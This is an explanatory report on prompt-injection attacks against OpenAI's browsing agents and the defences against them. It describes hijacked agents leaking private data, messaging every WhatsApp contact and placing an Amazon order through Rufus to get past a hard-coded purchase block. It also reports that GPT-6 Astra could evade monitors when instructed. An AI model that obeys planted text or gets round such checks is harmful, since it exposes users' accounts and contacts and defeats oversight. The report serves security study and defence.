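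Asking for confirmation at submission makes sense on a simple form, because the text stays in the browser until someone presses the button. But a script on the page can send each character as it is typed, as search boxes do to suggest results. Rehberger's page worked this way. His server had the email address before Operator reached any step that OpenAI's controls treated as a submission, so a confirmation request at that step could not have protected it. Some websites also save changes to settings without a button, so an agent could alter an account before the user was asked to confirm.

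Operator also had another type of confirmation, which typically appeared when a task moved from one website to another, closer to the right moment to ask. One of these messages described exactly what Operator was about to do, but most only warned that websites might contain conflicting instructions. Users cannot tell from such a warning which site is the problem or what data is about to move. Rehberger's earlier attempts had triggered the prompt injection monitor, but he refined the attack and tried again a few days later, often successfully.

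He sent OpenAI the details and videos about three weeks before he published them. The demonstrations kept working fairly reliably for about two more weeks, then stopped. OpenAI did not tell him what it had changed, and he expected other attacks would still work.

Rehberger also asked whether websites should be able to block agents from sensitive pages, such as account settings. Agents would have to identify themselves, because otherwise their requests look like those of the logged-in user. Such a block would have prevented the theft from Hacker News without relying on the model to judge the GitHub issue, but it would also have prevented agents from helping users with their settings.

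### Atlas in its first week

When Atlas launched in October 2025, its agent could not access saved passwords or use autofill data, according to an OpenAI help page quoted by Malwarebytes. These limits protected passwords, but the agent did not need one on sites where the user was already logged in. Atlas also had a logged-out mode, which kept the agent from using existing cookies, according to OpenAI's description quoted by Willison. In that mode, the agent was little help with tasks that needed an account unless the user approved a login.

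On launch day, a security researcher known as P1njc70r showed that text in a document could override a user's request in Atlas. According to Futurism, the researcher hid an instruction in a Google Docs file in barely legible grey letters. When asked to summarize the file, ChatGPT instead produced a short phrase the researcher had chosen. The Register successfully repeated the experiment.

This demonstration changed only the answer. It did not move data out of the document, open another site or alter an account. An attacker could use the same method to give the reader a false summary, which might matter for a contract or a medical report. The demonstration does not show whether the agent would have followed an attacker's instructions through several steps in someone's accounts.

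*Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) covers the clipboard demonstration from the same week, in which a page's buttons replaced the user's copied text with a malicious link. Pasting the link would take the user to a fake site, where they would lose a password or login code only if they entered it.

Nolan's article groups this attack with prompt injection, but the attack does not depend on the agent obeying planted text. The agent presses a button as part of its task, and the page's own code copies to the clipboard. Training a model to ignore strangers' instructions would therefore not prevent it. The attack worked because the agent and the user shared one browser on one computer. A separate clipboard for the agent would protect the user, though it would inconvenience anyone who wanted the agent to copy something for them.

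### BioShocking

LayerX reported a more serious attack on Atlas to OpenAI on 30 October 2025, nine days after the browser launched. LayerX published the attack in June 2026 as BioShocking, named after a video game whose main character has been manipulated into believing a false reality.

The user visits a malicious page and asks the agent to solve a puzzle on it. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, so the agent learns that the game has different rules from the real world. In the last step, the agent has to open another page and copy some text. That page redirects to a GitHub repository belonging to the user's employer, and the text is a set of login credentials. The agent enters them in the game, which gives them to the attacker.

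A malicious page can redirect any browser to GitHub, but the same-origin policy stops the page from reading what appears there. An agent gets around this limit by reading the repository itself and bringing the credentials back to the attacker.

LayerX tried the attack on five browsers and on Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, and all six agents disclosed the credentials. The researchers had put the harmless file there for the test. LayerX does not report how many times it ran the puzzle on each product.

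LayerX says the agents stopped applying their safety rules once they had accepted a fictional setting. This explanation fits the result, but LayerX does not describe a test in which an agent received the final task without the game. The redirect may have mattered as much as the fiction, because the instruction referred to a page in the game and did not mention GitHub. If so, an agent that was more suspicious of games could still be misled by a redirect in another task.

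LayerX recommends that agents ask the user before reading data in a logged-in account. This would have interrupted the puzzle before the agent saw the credentials, and it would have stopped Operator on the settings page, before it read the email address it later typed. But reading accounts is a large part of what people want these agents to do. Someone who has an agent sort their mail every morning would have to approve the same request each time, and would probably soon do so without reading it.

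*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the vendors' responses, as recorded by LayerX. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and three smaller companies did not reply. Anthropic tried to fix its extension, but LayerX says the patch failed. LayerX does not explain what OpenAI changed, so it is unclear whether the fix covers other ways of disguising a logged-in page.

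### From a newsletter to WhatsApp

A week after Atlas launched, Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) warned that hidden prompts on a malicious site might lead the browser's agent to book a hotel room, delete files or message someone in the user's contacts. On 11 January 2026, Zenity Labs told OpenAI that it had made Atlas message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts.

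Zenity presented the attack at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026. The talk, which Zenity listed as "Pwning Agentic Browsers with PleaseFix", also covered products from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. NDTV reported around 20 flaws in total.

The attack on Atlas began with a comment under a post on X. The user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the post. Atlas also read the comment, which led it to a fake sign-up page the researchers had built. The page presented its malicious instructions as steps required to finish signing up. Atlas then opened WhatsApp Web in the user's logged-in account, read the contact list and sent a phishing message to every contact.

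Zenity Labs calls this method intent collision. The agent combines the user's request with the attacker's instructions in a single plan. In the Google Docs demonstration, the user received a strange phrase instead of a summary, an obvious sign that something had gone wrong. The user has less reason to stop an agent that still appears to be working on the newsletter.

An attacker could comment under a popular post and reach anyone who gave Atlas a suitable task there, until somebody removed the comment. The attacker did not need to know the victim or control the original post. Like ShadowLeak, the attack was zero-click.

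The first version of Zenity Labs' attack page failed against Atlas, although a similar page had hijacked Perplexity's Comet browser. The researchers found four obstacles. Atlas checked whether the page looked malicious, scanned its text for prompt injection, and assessed whether the user intended to act on a sensitive site such as WhatsApp. OpenAI's standing instructions also required the model to ask before sending a message. The researchers overcame all four by changing how they presented their instructions and tying the malicious steps more closely to the user's request.

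Zenity Labs concluded that these defences were soft, meaning that each depended on a judgment that an attacker could influence. The clearest example is the confirmation rule, which Zenity Labs said was only an instruction to the model, so the model could follow the attacker's instructions instead. If software outside the model had held back every message until the user pressed a button, the planted text could not have supplied the user's confirmation.

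The user's one chance to notice was the ribbon that Atlas displays while the agent works, which had turned red because WhatsApp was a sensitive site and stayed red while the messages went out. Willison had written at Atlas's launch that its main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully at all times. A user who was watching could have closed the tab after the first message, but many people give a task to an agent so that they can do something else, and this user had only asked for a newsletter.

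The Indian Express reports that the message invited contacts to sign up for the same newsletter, and describes the attack as worm-like. For the attack to spread automatically, a contact would have to give the sign-up task to a vulnerable agent in a browser that was also logged in to WhatsApp. Zenity Labs describes messages sent from one account but does not report a second hijacked agent. The message could still work as ordinary phishing on people who don't use an agent, because it came from the account of someone they knew.

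The Zenity Labs demonstration shows that Atlas could complete every step of the attack after researchers had spent some time working out its defences. Zenity Labs does not report a success rate, so the demonstration does not show how often the finished attack would succeed against different users.

### The order that Amazon's assistant placed

The researchers used the same kind of comment and website to attack an Amazon account. Atlas added a product to the shopping cart and changed the delivery address to one the researchers chose. Nothing blocked the attack up to this point, even though the changed address could also misdirect the user's next order.

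Atlas then stopped before clicking the button that completes a purchase. Zenity Labs researchers tried for a couple of days to get past this and failed every time. They believe OpenAI wrote the limit into Atlas's code, so persuading the model could not remove it. They could only infer this from Atlas's behavior, but a coded limit explains the consistent refusals better than the model's own judgment would.

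The researchers found a way around the limit through Amazon's own website. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, can order the contents of a customer's cart when asked. Atlas could type messages, so they had it ask Rufus to complete the purchase. Rufus placed the order without any prompt injection, since the request came from the customer's logged-in account and looked ordinary.

OpenAI's limit covered only one button, although it was meant to prevent unauthorised purchases. Operator had a similar problem because it asked the user before submitting forms, but data could leave while it was typing. A website can add a new way to reach the same result at any time, and OpenAI might not know about it. Amazon could have protected the customer by requiring a separate confirmation for orders placed through Rufus, perhaps on the customer's phone, especially after a change of address.

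Accounts of the product differ. Zenity Labs says that the cart contained a tablet and that Rufus wrongly described the order as an Xbox due to arrive on Monday. NDTV and The Indian Express, both drawing on WIRED's reporting, also mention a tablet. SC Media reports that Atlas ordered something inexpensive and then convinced Rufus to swap it for an Xbox. Zenity Labs' account is more reliable because the company ran the test and includes the exchange with Rufus. SC Media seems to have mistaken Rufus's error for a real change to the order, unless the Black Hat talk covered another test.

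SC Media also reports that the researchers got Atlas to make a user's private GitHub repositories public. Zenity Labs' account of Atlas does not include this attack, so less is known about how it worked.

### Whether OpenAI fixed the problem

OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's report on 17 February 2026, citing "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments". After the talk in August, a spokesperson said OpenAI had deployed an update earlier in the year "to address the issue" and strengthen Atlas's protections. The spokesperson said these protections also covered the browser features in the new ChatGPT app.

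Zenity Labs says there is no patch, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also describes the findings as unpatched. The disagreement with OpenAI may be partly about what counts as a patch. OpenAI may have improved its classifiers enough to block the WhatsApp and Amazon demonstrations, which would fit its statement. Zenity objects that the agent would still read strangers' text while it had access to the user's accounts, so an attacker could look for another version that worked. In *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) calls the weaknesses in these browsers "design choices, not vulnerabilities".

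Neither company has published a test of the original attacks against the updated browser. Atlas stopped working four days after the talk, so outsiders can no longer run that test themselves.

### How Atlas compared with other browsers

Zenity Labs calls Atlas the most hardened browser of its kind that it has tested, and The Indian Express reports the same judgment. But SC Media says Chrome with Google's Gemini was the only browser that did well in the study.

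The sources seem to judge the browsers by different criteria. Zenity Labs bases its judgment on the limits built into Atlas, which could not reach the user's files or services running on their computer. In his summary, Bargury criticises Gemini for allowing access to such services. SC Media emphasises that the researchers could not get Gemini to tamper with local files, had difficulty sending it to a malicious address, and saw Google patch every flaw they reported. But it also says that Gemini deleted a user's rented servers on Amazon's cloud service. None of these sources scores the browsers on a common scale, so it remains unclear which was best protected.

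Wang and colleagues ran the same test on several browsers, but not on Chrome with Gemini. In each run, the agent first did an ordinary task on a page with private information, such as an email or bank account. The user then gave it another ordinary task, such as replying to a Reddit post, on a page where an attacker had planted instructions. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote the exact private information the attacker wanted.

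Atlas, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model, leaked the information in 99 of 150 runs, or 66 per cent. It did so in 29 of 30 runs where the second page was a Google Form, and in 12 of 30 where it was a GitHub issue. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 runs with one of Anthropic's models and in 100 of 150 with one of Google's. On this measure, Atlas was no safer than Comet, which Zenity Labs had found much easier to hijack. Atlas's additional limits on files and purchases would not have helped, because the agent only had to type text into a page.

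The researchers got these figures from pages they made to resemble well-known sites. Protections that depend on recognising a real address, such as WhatsApp's, may not have worked on these copies. The agent also had the private information in its history, whereas in Zenity's attack it had to go to a new site to find the contact list. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often Atlas would have sent the WhatsApp messages. It is also unclear whether the researchers tested Atlas before or after the update OpenAI mentioned.

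Agents can also mix data from two sites without an attack. Wang and colleagues embedded one site's page in another and asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, to summarise what it saw and write the summary on the outer page. The summary included the embedded site's data every time. They observed no such leaks when the agent visited the sites one after the other and neither contained planted instructions.

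### An origin check for agents

Wang and colleagues propose SOPGuard, a version of the same-origin policy for agents. It labels everything the agent reads with the origin of the page. When the agent summarises or rewrites that material, the new text inherits its sources' labels. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it names both origins and asks the user to approve or refuse.

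They chose to ask the user because many transfers are legitimate, such as sending a friend the delivery details of an order. They built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, where it prevented every leak in their benchmark and made tasks about 2 to 6 per cent slower. They also tested five existing tools that look for planted instructions on a page, and each either missed many attacks or raised many false alarms. WebSentinel missed almost no attacks but flagged between 6 and 44 per cent of clean pages, depending on the site. SOPGuard relies only on where the text came from, so it does not have to detect an attack.

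Tracing the source of an agent's text is harder than tracing the source of a script in an ordinary browser. SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to identify which earlier material each new sentence came from, because giving every sentence the labels of every page in the agent's history would cause constant interruptions. On tests with up to ten sites, two of the three models scored at least 0.955 out of 1 for how closely their labels matched those chosen by people. But the check is not fully independent, because the model that assigns the labels is also the one an attacker is trying to mislead.

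Applied to Operator, a check like this should have flagged the email address before the agent typed it, while the address was still private. It should also have flagged the new delivery address on Amazon and, if the text came from the researchers' website, the first WhatsApp message. SOPGuard examines text before the agent writes it, so it would be less useful against an attack that only requires clicks. For example, an agent could make a GitHub repository public without typing anything from another site, which would leave SOPGuard no text to compare.

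## OpenAI's training, monitoring and confirmation requests

Unlike SOPGuard, most of OpenAI's defences depend on judging the instructions on a page. The agent has to recognise text that isn't part of its task, a monitor has to detect attacks, and the agent has to identify actions serious enough to ask the user about. Logged-out browsing is an exception because it keeps the agent out of the user's accounts however the agent interprets the page.

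### Training the model to ignore planted text

OpenAI trains the model on tasks that include planted instructions and rewards it for ignoring them. This protection still depends on how the model responds to the page's text, which it receives along with the user's request, and an attacker may find wording that the training did not cover.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports an early test of these protections on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had fooled older versions of the model. The model was susceptible in 62 per cent of them with no protection, 47 per cent with written warnings alone, and 23 per cent in its finished form. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one to be truly concerning.

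A model can also reject too many instructions. Users often want an agent to follow instructions on a page, such as the steps for returning a parcel, so OpenAI cannot train the model to ignore them all. The model has to identify which instructions serve the user's request. Zenity's newsletter attack on Atlas exploited this need by making the malicious steps look like part of signing up.

### Monitors that pause the agent

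Operator's monitor checked the agent's screen for signs of prompt injection. OpenAI tested it on 77 attacks from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a system. The monitor missed one, a borderline case that had not worked on Operator. It wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 1 in 300.

That error rate is low, but attacks may be much rarer than 1 in 300. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every real one. Users may learn to dismiss warnings if most are false, which limits how sensitive OpenAI can make a monitor.

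After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, OpenAI updated its monitor and raised the share it caught from 79 to 99 per cent in a day. OpenAI learned that the monitor was missing some attacks only because its testers had found new methods.

In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3. Susceptibility on the same test fell from 23 to 20 per cent, a difference of about one of the 31 scenarios. OpenAI left the monitor unchanged and called it "the primary layer of defense". In February 2025 Rehberger had shown on Embrace The Red that a determined attacker could get past the monitor.

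OpenAI can look for the same attack across all its users and block it for everyone, because ChatGPT's agents run through its systems. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, welcomed this advantage but noted that it comes too late for the first victims. He was commenting on a post that Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote the day after Atlas launched, which called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

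OpenAI now also monitors GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, whenever customers use it with tools. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this monitor as a defence against misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that depart from what the user or OpenAI intended, so it could also catch some hijacked agents. The monitor is similar to an internal one that reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions. But OpenAI found that Astra puts less incriminating information in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI does not report testing whether a planted instruction could also make Astra evade them.

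### Confirmation requests and Watch Mode

The agent checks its next action against a policy that covers actions such as purchases and emails. If the policy applies, the agent stops and shows a confirmation request that describes the action, and the user approves or refuses. This protection fails if the agent does not ask, asks too late, or describes the action misleadingly.

OpenAI introduced confirmation requests largely to catch the agent's own mistakes. In an OpenAI test of 100 ordinary tasks, an unprotected version of Operator made 13 errors. Five were hard to reverse or potentially severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90 per cent. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have.

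ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91 per cent of such cases, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate. It asked almost every time before the most serious actions, with rates of 100 per cent for completing financial transactions and changing who could open a document, and 99.9 per cent for sending high-stakes messages.

OpenAI presents these as tests of whether the agent remembers to ask for confirmation during its work, and does not mention an attacker trying to stop it from asking. Zenity later got Atlas to message every WhatsApp contact without a confirmation request, so a score of 99.9 per cent on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how an agent behaves under attack.

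Even when the agent asks for confirmation, its question may repeat the attacker's story. In one Operator card example, a user asks the agent to check their email. Operator says it found an email from the user linking to a survey, which the user had supposedly asked it to complete, and asks whether to proceed. OpenAI counts this as a successful defence because the agent stopped, but a user in a hurry might accept the explanation and approve.

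OpenAI puts the confirmation policy in the model's standing instructions. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says this lets it change the policy quickly when it finds a problem. Zenity identified the same arrangement as a weakness in Atlas.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI measured the policy's effect by placing models in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous requests, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, and counting unintended outcomes. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. Astra made fewer mistakes without the policy, and its overall rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent.

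The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which occurred in 4.3 per cent of cases without it and 4.5 per cent with it. OpenAI does not give the number of tasks, so the increase may be due to chance. An agent can also leak data before it reaches a step that requires approval, as Operator did in Rehberger's test.

Watch Mode requires the user to supervise the agent on sensitive sites, such as email or banking. The agent is supposed to pause if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. When Willison tried it in Atlas on GitHub and an online banking site, the agent kept working after he switched to another application, so it could act without his supervision. Stuckey had said the pause applied when the user left the tab, so switching applications may not have counted.

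### Browsing without the user's accounts

In logged-out mode, a malicious page cannot use the agent to read the user's mail or message their contacts, even if the agent follows the page's instructions. The newsletter task in Zenity's attack probably did not require WhatsApp, and logged-out mode would have kept the agent out of the user's WhatsApp account.

But the user has to choose the mode in advance. For tasks that need an account, OpenAI suggests logging in only to the necessary sites. Stuckey recommended staying logged in for well-defined tasks on "very trusted sites". A trusted site can still display a stranger's text, such as a comment or a product review. Willison objected that OpenAI was leaving security decisions to users, which he considers an unfair burden for almost anyone.

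Logged-out mode also does not protect information already in the conversation. If Anna types her passport number into a request, a logged-out agent can still enter it on the wrong website.

### An attacker trained to hijack Atlas

Human testers can invent only so many attacks, so OpenAI also uses automated red teaming, in which one model searches for attacks that work on another. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an early version. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so the researchers needed a way to grade them. No single grader can cover every goal of a prompt injection, because an injection can aim at anything the user did not want, even an answer in a different language. As the title indicates, the researchers generated the rewards automatically.

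In December 2025 OpenAI described a more capable attacker that it had trained against the Atlas agent. The attacker starts with a harmful goal and drafts text to plant, for example in an email. It then sends the draft to a simulator, which predicts how the agent would behave if it came across the text during a task.

The simulator returns the agent's actions and reasoning. If the agent became suspicious, the attacker can use the reasoning to revise the email. The attacker repeats this several times before choosing a final version. It earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and training makes it more likely to use the same approach again.

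Radware had refined ShadowLeak by hand in a similar way, but OpenAI's attacker can also read reasoning that the company hides from users and can run on large amounts of computing power. OpenAI hopes these advantages will let it find attacks before outsiders do.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker places a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email, treats its instructions as authoritative, and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI's description doesn't mention a confirmation request, although the same post lists sending an email among the actions that should prompt one.

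According to OpenAI, earlier automated methods mostly found simple failures, such as making a model print a particular phrase or use a tool once. The new attacker could lead an agent through tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in outside reports or in OpenAI's human red teaming.

OpenAI then uses the successful attacks for adversarial training, in which the agent practises on them and learns to ignore the planted instructions. In the resignation email example, the agent would learn to write the out-of-office reply instead. OpenAI concentrates on attacks that still work against the current agent. By the time of the post, it had given all Atlas users a newly trained model. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve the monitors and the agent's standing instructions.

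The post gives no success rate from before or after the update, so readers cannot tell how much safer Atlas became. Zenity reported its WhatsApp attack to OpenAI 20 days later, though it may have run some of its tests on the earlier version. This kind of search would also be unlikely to find flaws in the surrounding software, such as the one that allowed the forged requests behind Tainted Memories, because it looks for text that misleads the agent.

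### GPT-Red

*OpenAI's GPT‑Red (2026)* describes a successor that learns by self-play, in which the attacker trains alongside a group of defender models. OpenAI rewards the attacker for causing a failure, and the defenders for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so a defender cannot earn the full reward by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT‑Red has to find new ones.

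Each practice scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as a web page banner or an email body, and what counts as success. OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train each of its main models since GPT-5.3, and the finished version to train GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

OpenAI used its own copy of the scenarios from a public competition to compare GPT-Red with people. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, against 13 per cent for the human participants. OpenAI does not say how many attempts each side made, and more attempts make a success more likely. Still, the gap suggests that a model can have many undiscovered weaknesses even when human testers rarely succeed.

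GPT-Red also attacked a working product, Andon Labs' AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI says that it disclosed the weaknesses and that new safeguards are being tested.

OpenAI emphasised in its announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or a developer. Most of the attacks on ChatGPT's agents are indirect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded against Sol 3.77 per cent of the time, about 75 times as often as direct ones. The rates for the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra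 and Luna, were 3.32 and 2.94 per cent.

### The figures in OpenAI's system cards

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, unless otherwise noted. OpenAI reported some of these results as the share resisted. It has also changed its tests several times, so a lower success rate for a newer model does not always mean the model is safer.

| Model and date | Attacks | Adapted to the defence? | What counted as failure | Failure rate |
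|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 31 scenarios that had fooled older versions | No | Following planted instructions | 23% |
| Operator with o3, May 2025 | The same test | No | Following planted instructions | 20% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Synthetic web pages, number not given | Not stated | Following irrelevant instructions or leaking data | 0.5% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Red-team scenarios in the visual browser, number not given | Not stated | Following irrelevant instructions | 5% |
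| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Red-team scenarios in the visual browser, number not given | Not stated | Leaking data already in the conversation | 22% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Red-team scenarios in the visual browser, number not given | Not stated | Fetching data and leaking it | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Known attacks through connectors, number not given | No | Letting planted text override instructions | 0.0% |
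| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Stronger attacks on search and function calls, number not given | No | Letting planted text override instructions | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red, number not given | Yes | Doing tasks outside the user's request | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red, number not given | Yes | Doing tasks outside the user's request | 0.21% |
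| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan | No | Taking a harmful action | 8.5% within 15 attempts |

The 2025 results are no longer current, but they cover the period when researchers demonstrated many of the exploits. ChatGPT agent resisted 67 per cent of the attacks that required it to fetch private data and leak it, compared with 75 per cent for the o3 version of Operator. It therefore did worse than its predecessor on the test closest to the exploits, although it had access to more tools. These figures are for the model alone, without monitors or confirmation requests. Several security companies also tested the full product, but OpenAI published no success rates from their work and withheld details of the attacks to avoid helping attackers.

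GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9 per cent of known connector attacks, and GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1 per cent. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both resisted 100 per cent, rounded to the nearest tenth. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports another perfect score for the version of Sol that ordinary ChatGPT began using in August. OpenAI has since dropped the test because it no longer separates recent models. GPT-Red's attacks still worked on Sol 3.77 per cent of the time, so the perfect scores mainly show that OpenAI had dealt with attacks it already knew about.

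Astra's 0.21 per cent comes from a test with GPT-Red, whose approach OpenAI had also used to train Astra. Astra may therefore resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than attacks an outsider would invent. For jailbreaks, OpenAI took half of the fixed test prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it describes no such separation for prompt injection.

The test with Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, partly addresses this, because the attacks came from Gray Swan's competitions. Astra failed at least once in 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5 per cent of cases, compared with 27.0 per cent for Sol. Gray Swan had collected the attacks by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so nobody had tailored them to it. A new competition targeting Astra might produce more effective attacks.

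### How a small failure rate grows

An attacker can try repeatedly, so even a failure rate of 0.21 per cent can matter. Suppose Anna has ChatGPT process every new email, and someone sends her 100 different malicious messages. If each has a 0.21 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9979¹⁰⁰, or about 81 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 19 per cent. In general, for a failure rate *p* and *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Sol's rate of 3.77 per cent, it would be about 98 per cent for the same 100 emails.

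This calculation assumes that each email has the same chance of success whether or not the earlier ones failed. But a model that detects one malicious email will probably detect others like it, so 100 similar messages may achieve little more than the first. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, can improve the next attempt. OpenAI might also notice the campaign and block it before the hundredth email.

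OpenAI's 0.21 per cent is an average across many scenarios, so Astra might fail occasionally in all of them, or often in a few and never in the rest. The Gray Swan result is consistent with both. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, a success rate of 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts would mean a rate of about 0.6 per cent per attempt. But a model that always failed in 8.5 per cent of scenarios and never in the others would produce the same result.

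An attacker with no particular victim in mind could send one malicious email to each of 100,000 people. At a success rate of 0.21 per cent, about 210 of these attacks would succeed on average, whether or not their outcomes were independent, provided that ChatGPT read every message and the test rate held in real inboxes. Always-on agents, such as the "dots" OpenAI added to the Astra card in late September 2026, could give attackers more opportunities because these agents do not wait for a user to start each task.

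### Success rates measured by outsiders

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the competition whose scenarios OpenAI copied for GPT-Red. Gray Swan ran it with a prize fund of $40,000. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-5 models in between.

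The competition was not fully independent of the companies whose models it tested. AI companies, including OpenAI, helped design and sponsor it, and OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper. The UK and US governments' AI security institutes also took part.

In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that concealed it, a stricter standard than in OpenAI's tests. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a malicious message gets the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a model judged the answer.

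In other ways the participants had an easier task than a real attacker, because they could see the conversation before the attack and knew which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning turned off.

Participants could try an attack as often as they liked and submit only the promising versions for judging. About 3 per cent of all attempts succeeded, compared with about 13 per cent of the 67,634 submissions. The higher figure better represents an attacker who practises first and then sends the best version, as Radware did with ShadowLeak. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of them.

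The competition used simulated tasks and no ChatGPT products. In Wang and colleagues' test, Atlas leaked private information in about two-thirds of runs, which is the closest thing to an independent attack success rate for a ChatGPT product. Atlas was using GPT-5.5, which had a perfect score on OpenAI's connector test, so the model's resistance to the attacks in OpenAI's test did not carry over to those in Wang and colleagues' test.

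No independent success rate has been found for Workspace Agents, the browser in the new desktop app, or any ChatGPT agent running on Astra.

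## Limits on what ChatGPT can reach, including Lockdown Mode

The failure rates in OpenAI's system cards measure how often an attacker's text gets a model to misbehave. Whether the attacker gets Anna's passport number also depends on what ChatGPT can do once the text has misled it. OpenAI can train the model to refuse to send the number, or build the surrounding software so that the model cannot send it.

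A model that refuses an injected instruction in one email may follow it in a more persuasive one, because the email's text affects the model's output. A block enforced by ordinary software applies the same rule whatever the email says.

OpenAI made this case in its March 2026 post on designing agents, where it compared an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers lie or make threats, and the employer expects its staff to be fooled occasionally. Its software therefore limits the refunds a worker can give, even when a customer has completely convinced the worker.

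The same post uses source-sink analysis, a method from security engineering. A source is a way for an attacker to influence a system, such as an email that ChatGPT reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. An attack needs both. People use agents largely to read what others have written, so OpenAI cannot remove many sources without making the agents much less useful. Willison likewise thinks the ability to send data out is by far the easiest of his three conditions to restrict.

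Such a limit prevents only the outcome it blocks, and it fails if data can leave in a way the developers overlooked.

### When the user has to judge an address

OpenAI checks addresses against its index of public pages. This is a limit of this kind because the result doesn't depend on the model's assessment of the site's trustworthiness.

If there is no match and the agent doesn't go elsewhere, the user has to decide whether to open the link. OpenAI shows them a warning titled "Check this link is safe", which displays the full address and lets them copy or open it. Anna would probably recognise her passport number in the address, but she might miss it in a different notation, like the one Radware used in ShadowLeak, because many ordinary addresses also contain long strings of meaningless characters.

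An OpenAI help page gives a harmless example, a link to a car search that includes the user's location. The link is useful, but it also reveals to the search service that the user lives in London. Software can detect that the link contains something from the conversation, but it can't determine whether the user minds sharing it.

When a website opts out of indexing by OpenAI, ChatGPT requires confirmation before opening any link to it, so the site's users will see many unnecessary warnings.

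OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, and that the address check deals with the rare cases in which the model complies. It gives no figures for either claim. Programs that ChatGPT creates in Canvas, its workspace for writing and code, run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can detect unexpected communication and ask for the user's consent. Apps inside ChatGPT use a similar sandbox.

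### What Lockdown Mode turns off

The address check still lets ChatGPT contact outside servers. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI introduced on 13 February 2026, removes much of that access. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" certain tools, meaning they stay off regardless of the model's input or reasoning.

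With the setting on, ChatGPT can browse only web pages that OpenAI has already cached, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. If an email tells ChatGPT to open an address ending in Anna's passport number, the attacker's server receives nothing. This should also prevent the slow leak through known addresses that Rehberger described, because reading a cached copy doesn't contact the site.

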